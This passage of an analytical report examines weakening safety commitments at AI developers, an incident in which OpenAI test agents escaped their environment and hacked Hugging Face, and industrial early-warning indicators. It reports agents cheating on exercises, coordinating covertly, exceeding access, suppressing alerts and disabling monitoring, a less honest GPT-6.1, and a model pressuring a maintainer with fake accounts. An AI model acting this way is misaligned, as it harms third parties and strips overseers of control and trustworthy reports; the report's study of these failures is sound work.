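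| Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on rivals | No exception (December 2023) | May adjust its requirements after a rival's risky release, under four conditions (April 2025) |
| OpenAI, on fine-tuned models | Test versions adapted to bring out dangerous abilities | Required mainly for models whose files it will publish |
| Anthropic, on pausing | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Delay if it leads the race and the risk is significant (February 2026) |

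Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone in those circumstances. The argument has force, since a pause by one company does not remove the danger from its competitors' models. It is also convenient for a company whose revenue depends on staying near the front. A condition based on who is leading can fail if two developers each believe the other is ahead, because neither then has to slow down.

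Chris Painter of METR, the nonprofit that later examined the Hugging Face attack, told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where each accepted defect became the precedent for accepting the next. A company can move a fixed threshold, so having one isn't enough to prevent this, but the change would at least be visible. Anthropic promised regular risk reports in exchange, and if they are candid, the new policy has some advantages for outsiders.

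In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. They said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Some of the companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The reviewers urged Anthropic, which had the best overall grade in the index, to restore its earlier commitment, and urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' consent.

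Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers' opinions affect the grades more than they affect the finding about pauses, which readers can check by comparing old and new policies. The index also credits several companies with broadening their safety rules. Google DeepMind, for example, extended its framework to cover manipulation and the use of models inside the company.

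Developers can loosen a rule without rewriting it, by not following it or by reading it narrowly. OpenAI's framework calls for protections against a model acting deceptively during heavy use inside the company once the model is rated High for hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted OpenAI had properly put these protections in place, and that others had made a similar accusation in February. OpenAI had disputed the earlier accusation, saying the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Someone reading only the framework would not have known that OpenAI interpreted it this way.

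### The models OpenAI held back

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced that the company was pausing work on Astra wherever security was not yet strict enough.

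OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. That pause is a different kind of evidence from the restrictions on Astra, because it followed an incident that had already harmed another company. The restrictions followed a test result, before anyone outside had used the model, and a safety framework is supposed to produce decisions like that.

The slowdown required more computing power and delayed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it watches. The company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on hold until August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the Critical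 level but that its safeguards were now sufficient for release.

That judgment may not have been fully independent, because OpenAI was still working out the security requirements for such models while Astra waited for release. The people setting the standard knew which product it would delay. The company also continued some smaller-scale work on Astra, so whether it kept its April 2025 promise to halt depends on what counts as "further development". Only nine months earlier, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. But under the framework, OpenAI assesses ability and safeguards separately, so releasing a Critical model with strong safeguards was not necessarily a change in the rules.

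OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was clearer. On September 28, the company said it would not release the model, which it had been about to launch. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone, so OpenAI gave up improvements that customers would have wanted.

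When OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The delay shows that an objection based on tests could still stop a launch after OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July. The week before the announcement, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the GPT-6.1 announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over safety.

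That pressure may have made the decision easier, and so may the fact that customers already had a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for only a few weeks. The tested earlier version would have protected the GPT-4o launch in 2024 in much the same way. The decision would be harder if OpenAI needed the model to catch up with a competitor and had nothing else ready to sell. The cancellation is good evidence that a failed test can stop a launch, but it doesn't show how much revenue the company would give up because of one.

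### Faster testing, or less of it?

A shorter test period can be an improvement. If software runs 10,000 questions overnight instead of having people ask them over several weeks, the company loses nothing by finishing early. But simple arithmetic limits how much of OpenAI's reported change automation can explain. Suppose software takes over a fraction *f* of the original work and does it *k* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. Then:

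new time ÷ old time = (1 − f) + f/k

To cut 26 weeks to one, software would have to take over at least 96 percent of the work, even if the automated part took no time. If it took over only 80 percent, the rest would still last more than five weeks.

OpenAI could also have saved time by hiring more testers, starting on unfinished versions or reusing tests it had designed for GPT-4. Some of the work done in the six months spent on GPT-4 may no longer have been needed. The time saved therefore doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test. But citing automation is an incomplete explanation unless OpenAI also says what happened to the slow work, such as experts exploring a model without a script.

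A developer could check whether its new, shorter testing process still finds serious faults by running it on an old model whose faults it already knows. If six months of testing and a year of public use had revealed 50 serious faults in that model, and the one-week process found 48 of them, the company would have good grounds for calling the process faster and not merely shorter. If it found only 30, the 20 missed faults would show where the process falls short. The testers should not know the faults in advance, and the faults should include some that took months to find, such as the abilities GPT-4's tester described.

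This check would not reveal whether the process can find new kinds of fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and soon withdrew it. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI later explained that it had no specific test for this behavior before release, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Another month of the same tests would probably have given the same result. A rule requiring OpenAI to investigate the testers' unease before the launch, with enough time to do it, might have helped.

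More autonomous models make this problem worse. OpenAI found that its existing tests had missed unwanted behavior in an internal model designed to work for very long periods. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests could anticipate everything a model might do, so it also needed monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back a release. This is a sound reason to monitor models after launch, but a hurried company could also use it to justify testing less beforehand.

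Astra's tests show what developers can learn with more time. The model scored 100 percent on an existing test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. A team with only a few days might have had to stop at the first score, without knowing whether it reflected skill or memory.

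Test results from one version of a model can be a poor guide to the next, even when the names suggest a small update. In OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was its best-behaved model so far, but within weeks GPT-6.1 did worse on honesty and on staying within its instructions. Testers who work mainly on a checkpoint to save time therefore need to repeat at least the most important tests on the model that customers will get.

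An outside auditor could learn a lot from a dated log for each release that shows when testers received the final version, which planned tests they dropped, when the last important result arrived and when executives approved the launch. If the last result regularly arrives the evening before approval, the developer has almost no time to act on it.

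## What do the agent incidents of 2026 show about the organizations behind them?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest an AI developer has come to an organizational accident. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack by giving agents running on them exercises in a closed test environment. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many agents got stuck on exercises that may have been impossible and looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and code.

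About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their exercises. KQED reported that Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests. The attack injured nobody, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for more than six weeks.

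### From the first warning to the attack

OpenAI published its account on August 26 as a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whom the team told.

On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied software. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

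A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server. Security staff found that agents had taken administrator control, so they took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

Responders had identified the message board on June 27, but the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it, or did not understand its importance, when they dealt with the crash. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA, though OpenAI has not explained how the information got lost. As a result, staff repaired the server and then let the same research model resume the same kind of test.

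OpenAI was also slow to discover the attack. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff found the agents only on July 19, after an alert about the company's own systems, and connected them to the break-in on July 20.

OpenAI admits a mistake in its summary, which says that some of the early warnings "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report uses "could have", which describes only a missed opportunity.

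### Who was watching?

OpenAI ran the test environment, including the server, which used another company's software. In its published account, OpenAI does not name the team that owned the environment or the team that ran the evaluation. Security tools checked for signs of intrusion, but OpenAI did not use its best tool for spotting misbehavior on these evaluations, a monitor that checks the reasoning models write as they work. It already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents.

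OpenAI had a good reason to remove filters that block hacking, since the filters would have made the test useless. That reason doesn't explain the missing monitors, which could have watched the agents without lowering their scores. Cost is a possible explanation, because such monitoring uses a lot of computing power, but no published document confirms this.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they may be worse at catching a different one. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the evaluation continued after the security team received one on June 27.

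OpenAI's account contains little about how employees could raise concerns before the attack. The best evidence that production pressure contributed is still The New York Times's report that executives answered the emailed warning about monitoring by citing release dates. However, OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the attack, so that model had no launch date to meet.

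### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever it trains or evaluates a model with access to tools that is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It also moved staff to security and safety work and restricted what its test environments can reach. At the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Fortune (2026).

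The most important organizational change concerns severe alerts. Responders now have 30 minutes to show that one is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, an evaluation could continue unless someone decided it had to be stopped. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Barkett and colleagues describe the opposite shift at NASA before the Challenger launch.

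OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when to report a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Parts of this were still plans in August. A 30-minute deadline only helps if the alert arrives, and in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

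### Did a reorganization cause the attack?

The dates rule out some explanations.

| Date | Test environment | Safety organization |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2025 | | Several teams share Preparedness work |
| February 2026 | | Preparedness gets a new head |
| Late May 2026 | A team sees agents using a message board and the internet | |
| June 27 | On-call staff let the evaluation continue | |
| July 5–7 | Staff rebuild the server and restart evaluations | |
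| July, exact day unclear | | Safety teams move under a research executive |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI discovers its role and announces it | |
| End of July | | Preparedness reportedly splits up, which OpenAI disputes |
| October 1 | | News breaks that OpenAI dismissed three safety staff |

The reported split of the Preparedness team, which came about two weeks after the attack, and the October dismissals were too late to have caused it. TNW dates the merger of safety and research only to July, so it may have come before or after the attack. Either way, it came too late to explain why staff failed to act on the warnings in May and June. Preparations for the merger might have distracted managers when they restarted the evaluations on July 7, as reorganization distracted the Nimrod team, but no source reports this.

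Earlier changes to OpenAI's Preparedness team are more plausible causes. OpenAI had already spread out the team's work, which included tests of hacking ability, and the team's newest head had been in the job for only about three months when the first warning came. Both changes could have left people unsure who should act, but neither OpenAI nor METR reports that this happened.

OpenAI acknowledges a problem with how it divided responsibility. It found that misbehavior by agents did not fit neatly into its categories for safety and security incidents, and that responding could require people from several specialist teams. Reorganization helped cause the attack if someone used to be responsible for such incidents and lost that duty when OpenAI moved teams around. If nobody ever had the duty, OpenAI failed to create a role that its more capable models had made necessary. The mapping exercise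 that Britain's HSE recommends could show which explanation is right, but it would require records of who held which duties in early 2025 and in June 2026, and OpenAI has published neither.

The evidence is much stronger for missing monitors and poor communication between teams than for reorganization. Both weaknesses existed before the attack and fit Reason's idea of latent conditions. It is still unknown whether they came from decisions about money, staffing or schedule, as the weaknesses behind the Texas City and Columbia accidents did.

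### When a government runs the test

In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) that the model had internet access during the test and its cyber safeguards were off.

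OpenAI trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, designed their test environment and decided how closely to watch them. In the British case, Anthropic supplied the model and a public institute ran the test. The institute does not sell AI models, so an agent can evidently cause trouble during a test even when the tester has no product to launch. This weakens the argument that commercial pressure is necessary for such incidents, though it may still have contributed at OpenAI.

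The British arrangement also divides responsibility between the developer, which may know more about how its model misbehaves, and an outside tester, which controls what the model can reach. They need to agree in advance on who watches the model, who can stop the test and who warns any third party it might affect.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he considers unlawful.

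OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

No court has tested the allegations yet. The hardest to prove may be that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Its own account shows that some employees saw agents breaking the rules, and the emails reported by The New York Times show that executives had heard a general warning about monitoring. Neither shows that executives knew before July 19 that agents were escaping from the test environment.

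The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, which could mean anything from opening one forbidden web page to taking over a server.

CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Internal messages about deadlines and staffing would show far more about the organization. Alabama issued its own subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and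 Sam Altman* (2026).

### How deep were the inquiries?

METR's investigation was independent in some respects, but OpenAI set its limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove nonpublic information from their report. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, mostly about what the agents did and why. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.

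METR was open about these limits. It took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its drafting choices took into account the risk that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The agents' records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

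| Inquiry | Main evidence | Coverage of management decisions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | Internal records | Monitoring and incident response |
| METR's | About 1,300 agent transcripts and conversations with nine researchers | Outside its scope |
| California's | Public information, redacted messages and OpenAI's admissions | Allegations about culture and policy |
| US Chemical Safety Board's, on Texas City | 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents | Budgets, staffing, training and schedules |

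The Chemical Safety Board's investigation took about two years, so it would be unfair to expect the same depth from METR in six days. According to The Decoder, METR has called for fuller investigations, which it thinks could take weeks or months. But it mainly wants to look for root causes in how developers train their models. An investigator could identify all of those causes without learning why a company left a test unmonitored.

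OpenAI said in July that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee its review, as Fortune (2026) reported. The committee could have asked about management decisions, but OpenAI's technical report does not give its conclusions. Several questions that a full accident investigation would normally pursue have no public answer:

- **Budget:** Who decided not to monitor these evaluations, and did the cost in compute influence the decision? Had anyone asked for money to improve the test environment and been refused?
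- **Staffing:** How many people were on call on June 27, and had they been trained to recognize misbehaving agents? Did the number of people supervising tests grow as OpenAI ran more agents?
- **Schedule:** Who approved the restart on July 7, and what would a longer pause have delayed?
- **Responsibility:** Which team saw the first warning in May, whom did it tell, and had that person's duties changed in an earlier reorganization?

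## Which early warnings of safety decline have worked in other industries?

OpenAI's staff saw agents breaking the rules in May and June 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Oil, chemical and nuclear companies try to collect such signs routinely, so that managers can see a safeguard weakening before it contributes to an accident. Leading indicators, such as the share of inspections done on time, are meant to give this warning. Lagging indicators, such as the number of leaks or injuries, count harm or failures after they occur.

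Studies support a few of these measures, mainly employee surveys and repair backlogs. Their links to safety are modest, and the measures are more useful for comparing many sites than for predicting trouble at a single site.

### Two measures for each safeguard

Britain's standard guide to measuring process safety is the Health and Safety Executive's *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006). HSE wrote it with the Chemical Industries Association after investigating incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland. It argues that companies rely too much on counting failures, when chance often decides whether a failure is minor or catastrophic.

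A company that follows the guide starts by asking what could go wrong. Suppose a chemical tank could burst because its parts wear out. The safeguard is a program of inspection and maintenance, and success means that no safety-critical equipment fails through wear. The number of such failures is the lagging indicator. The company then asks which parts of the program have to go right every time, and which tend to deteriorate. It uses the answers to choose a leading indicator, such as the percentage of safety-critical equipment that staff inspect on schedule.

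HSE's lagging indicators count the failure of a safeguard even if nothing leaks and nobody is hurt. They can therefore still give early warning of a major accident, while other safeguards are holding.

Managers also set a tolerance for each leading indicator, the point at which they want to hear about a problem. They might require every inspection to happen on time or accept some delay. HSE wants senior managers to set the tolerance, rather than the person who runs the inspections, and to follow up every breach.

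The two measures are more informative together than apart:

| Inspections on schedule? | Failures through wear? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Few | The safeguard is working |
| Yes | Many | The inspections don't prevent failures |
| No | Few | The company is measuring something that matters little, or has been lucky |
| No | Many | The safeguard has deteriorated |

When a company misses inspections but has few failures, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suggests only that the company has chosen the wrong leading indicator. That advice could be dangerous because, as Rasmussen warned, other safeguards may be hiding the effects of the neglect. Before it drops the measure, the company should check that luck or those safeguards don't explain the low number of failures.

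HSE recommends only a few indicators, since busy managers lose interest in long lists. It also wants companies to review their indicators every few years, because staff cuts or lost skills can create risks that the old ones do not cover.

### The four tiers of Recommended Practice 754

After the Texas City explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop process safety indicators together. The oil industry had no standard measure of process safety at the time, and according to API (2024), some companies judged it by their injury figures. API recorded that the steelworkers and two other unions withdrew from the drafting committee in August 2009, which left mostly companies and trade bodies on the committee.

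API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), now in its third edition, divides indicators into four tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Example measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with serious consequences | Fires or explosions that do more than $100,000 in damage |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Fires or explosions that do more than $2,500 in damage |
| 3 | Challenges to safeguards that stop short of Tier 1 or 2 harm | Times when equipment ran outside its safe limits |
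| 4 | How well the company carries out its safety routines | Share of training completed on schedule |

Tiers 1 and 2 are lagging indicators with standard definitions, so companies can compare their results. API collects this data every year and publishes key figures for the industry. Each company defines its own measures for Tiers 3 and 4, which API treats as leading indicators and does not collect. As a result, outsiders are less likely to see the measures with the best chance of giving early warning.

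A single site can't rely on Tier 1, because serious events are too rare. API calculates the rate as:

rate = number of events × 200,000 / hours worked

If a refinery averages one serious (Tier 1) event every four years and the events are independent, it will have none in about 78 percent of years. If the risk doubles, it will still have none in about 61 percent of years, so a year without one is almost no evidence that the refinery is as safe as before.

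### Culture surveys at nuclear plants

Surveys can produce data every year, even at a site with no accidents. The most useful test of them at nuclear plants is *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014). It used a summer 2010 survey with 2,876 usable responses from 63 US nuclear sites, 97 percent of the sites then operating. Employees rated statements on topics such as whether managers put safety ahead of production and whether colleagues promptly reported problems.

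The researchers correlated each site's average score with its record that year and the next. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. A negative correlation here means that sites with better scores tended to have fewer problems.

| Problem at the site | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety concerns reported to the regulator | −0.21* | −0.36 |
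| Extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23* | −0.30 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11* | −0.31 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22* |
| Injury accidents | 0.01* | −0.25* |

*Not statistically significant.

The scores were significantly correlated with 7 of 11 measures of the following year's performance. By chance alone, about one test in 20 would give such a result. But the correlations were modest. A correlation of −0.27 means the survey accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in shutdowns. If both measures followed a bell curve, a site in the bottom half of the survey would have about a 59 percent chance of being in the worse half for shutdowns the next year, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

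Some questions were much more useful than others. The score for a questioning attitude, which covered whether staff noticed and reported problems, correlated at −0.48 with the next year's reports to the regulator. Statements about employees' own responsibility for safety were nearly useless because almost everyone agreed strongly with them. Ratings of training had the strongest correlation with shutdowns in 2010, at −0.46, but this weakened to −0.09 in 2011.

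Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey cannot show that a poor culture caused the problems. Some sites may also have already been in trouble in 2010 and stayed that way, in which case managers would have learned little from the survey. Still, the results are similar to those of earlier reviews covering many industries, which found correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 between safety culture and accidents and injuries.

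### Surveys and leaks on offshore platforms

Norwegian researchers have tested surveys against oil and gas leaks, a more direct precursor of disaster. A leak may harm nobody, but it can destroy a platform if it ignites.

Several early attempts to explain hydrocarbon leaks were inconclusive. A larger study, *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors* (Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues, 2010), found that the number of leaks correlated significantly with safety climate, which means employees' shared view of how seriously their workplace takes safety. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) used 2,188 survey responses from one company with 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse safety climate scores had more leaks in the following 12 months, and the scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did.

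However, worse scores also went with more leaks in the 12 months before the survey. Employees who have just lived through several leaks may reasonably rate their workplace lower, so the survey could partly reflect past leaks. It can still be useful as a warning if leaks tend to continue.

Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016), in *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, examined whether safety climate surveys could have warned managers at three Norwegian offshore installations that came close to a major accident. Only one installation had scored below the industry average a year before its close call. The scores had also changed so little over time that the researchers doubted managers would have acted on them.

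Three cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the result fits the nuclear figures, because a modest correlation across dozens of sites can coexist with many missed warnings at individual sites. A good score is therefore a weak reason to be less vigilant.

### Overdue maintenance

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, commissioned a study of repairs that staff had identified but not carried out, using data from 2015 to 2023. Sites with a large or growing backlog of these repairs had more incidents than expected, and their employees were more likely to think poor maintenance was making the site less safe. Havtil's summary gives the direction of these links but not their size. Havtil says the warning sign was a rising backlog offshore and an excessive one onshore. This difference is a reason for some caution, because researchers who try several versions of a measure are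 more likely to find one that fits by chance.

British figures appear to contradict the study. The Energy Institute's *UK backlog of safety critical maintenance offshore* reports that the backlog had grown since companies began reporting it in 2009, yet there were only 77 leaks in about a year from April 2014, the fewest on record. But the industry had run a campaign to halve leaks, and OE Digital's *Tackling the backlog* reports that they fell by 48 percent. The campaign could have reduced leaks everywhere while platforms with larger backlogs still leaked more than others. Neglected equipment can also take years to fail. The British trend is therefore good evidence against using a national backlog to predict next year's leaks, but weaker evidence against using backlogs to compare the risk of leaks at different sites.

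A count of overdue repairs can also miss a growing backlog. In Norway, the hours of offshore repairs identified but not yet done rose by about 8.5 percent in 2024, while the hours of repairs past their deadline stayed roughly level. Companies can also lower the overdue count by moving deadlines. The regulator, Havtil, found that they increasingly used risk assessments to justify postponing maintenance, often several times and without assessing the risk adequately.

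### Overtime and staff turnover

The evidence that long hours harm workers is stronger than the evidence that they cause major accidents. Relias Media's *Overtime* describes a review by the US government's workplace safety research institute, in which overtime was associated with worse general health or more injuries, illnesses or deaths in 16 of 22 studies. Four studies of long shifts found that workers became less alert and had more injuries between the ninth and twelfth hours. Other studies found no connection between long hours and health or performance.

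The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered an update of its policy on working hours in 1985. It considered the existing policy adequate for safety because nobody had identified overtime as a contributor to reportable events. This is only slight evidence against overtime as a predictor, since an incident report may describe a mistake without recording how tired the person was. The NRC imposed binding limits on hours in 2008. At Texas City, the operator's 29 consecutive 12-hour shifts would have been visible on a timesheet long before the explosion.

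The case for watching staff turnover is more indirect. Neither the Ontario injury claims nor Texas City's run of nine plant managers shows that a particular turnover rate predicts major accidents. An overall rate can also hide the departures that matter most. A site that loses 20 of its 400 employees has a turnover rate of 5 percent whether or not those 20 include everyone who understands the emergency shutdown system. A count of safety-critical posts that are vacant or held by newcomers would be more informative.

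### Good ratings before bad news

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a crack and corroded more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have rapidly lost cooling water.

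The NRC had considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer. Government auditors concluded in 2004 that this reputation had led the NRC to inspect less and ask fewer questions. The NRC was therefore less likely to discover that its assessment was wrong.

Evidence of the damage had built up for years. Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid during earlier shutdowns, and filters in a radiation monitor kept clogging with rust. Leakage had risen but remained below the legal limit. Inspectors knew about some of these signs but did not recognize their importance or fully pass them on. FirstEnergy later blamed a focus on production combined with doing the minimum regulations required.

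Davis-Besse is also a reason to be cautious about the nuclear survey results. Several of the outcomes that Morrow and colleagues tried to predict were the regulator's own findings and oversight levels, so a plant could do well on both the survey and the regulator's measures while having a fault that neither detected.

Injury rates have misled companies even more often. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, managers from BP and the rig's owner were visiting to celebrate seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work. Low injury rates also falsely reassured people at the Longford gas plant and at Texas City. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) cautions that leading indicators do not predict the future either, though they give managers a chance to act.

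### When managers are paid for the number

A measure can also lose its value when a company starts to reward it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. This can happen to a measure such as the repair backlog even if no one lies.

Suppose a site has 100 overdue repairs. Ten are dangerous faults that take 20 hours each to fix, and 90 are minor ones that take two hours each. With 180 hours, the maintenance crew could fix nine of the dangerous faults and leave 91 repairs overdue, or fix all the minor ones and leave ten. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of overdue repairs would do better to choose the minor ones, which would cut the backlog by 90 percent but leave every dangerous fault unrepaired.

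A short repair backlog was a sign that a site had enough staff and took repairs seriously. Once managers receive a bonus for keeping the backlog short, it may show only that they have found ways to shorten the list, so a correlation that researchers found before the bonus may no longer hold.

Managers can also change what people report. If a bonus depends on low injury numbers, as at Texas City, a supervisor has a reason to discourage workers from reporting injuries. Managers can also influence survey scores by hinting at the answers that would help the team. A sudden improvement in any rewarded measure could therefore reflect either better safety or pressure on reporting. Even without a bonus, a rise in reports of small failures may mean that staff have become more willing to speak up, not that failures have increased. Mistakes can distort figures too. Norway's onshore plants appeared to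 have many more leaks between 2020 and 2023, but Havtil found that part of the increase came from companies reporting incidents that did not meet its criteria.

Rewards sometimes get useful work done. When Texas City stopped counting completed process safety tasks toward bonuses, staff completed fewer of them. HSE's paired measures offer some protection against gaming, because a manager who does only superficial inspections will still have equipment that fails. It also helps if someone other than those being measured chooses the measures. For AI developers, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria instead of accepting the company's, and to protect those criteria from gaming.

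### Which measures have the best support?

The best-supported early warnings are small failures of safeguards, surveys of how staff deal with problems, and trends in unfinished repairs. The case for tracking small failures rests mainly on how accidents happen, since a leak is often the first step toward an explosion. Comparisons between sites support the other two measures.

| Measure | Support as a warning of major accidents | Can an outsider collect it? |
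|---|---|---|
| Leaks, emergency shutdowns and other small failures | Good, if people report them honestly | Sometimes, through a regulator |
| Surveys on questioning and reporting problems | Moderate across sites, poor for one site | Usually needs access to staff |
| Trend in unfinished safety-critical repairs | Moderate across sites | Needs company or regulator records |
| Overtime | Good for personal harm, weak for major accidents | Needs timesheets or staff accounts |
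| Staff turnover | Indirect | Partly, from public departures |
| Injury rate | Poor | Often |

Regulators can make some internal measures public. The NRC publishes data on unplanned shutdowns and inspection findings for each US reactor. But a nuclear industry body owned the survey data and shared them with the NRC under a formal agreement.

Journalists can sometimes obtain maintenance figures too. The Press and Journal used documents from HSE to report on safety problems at 15 North Sea oil and gas sites. One site, the Magnus platform, had 17,800 hours of overdue safety-critical maintenance on December 1, 2022. Inspectors raised that figure with the platform's operator in February 2023, so it was more than two months old before the public could see it.

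## What could reveal safety decline at an AI developer from outside?

In other industries, repair backlogs and staff surveys are among the best-supported warning signs of declining safety, but companies usually don't publish either. Outsiders mostly see an AI developer's job changes, publication dates, policy documents and disclosed incidents. These can show that something has changed, but seldom why it changed.

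### Nine signs to track

Nobody has tested whether any of the signs below predicts accidents at AI developers. They are worth watching because they resemble warning signs in other industries, but they can also have innocent explanations, so they need checking before anyone draws a conclusion.

| Sign | Where to find it | Counterpart elsewhere | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff shrink as a share of headcount | LinkedIn, company statements, share filings for the total | Cuts to training staff around Texas City | The company hired many salespeople, or AI agents took over routine tests |
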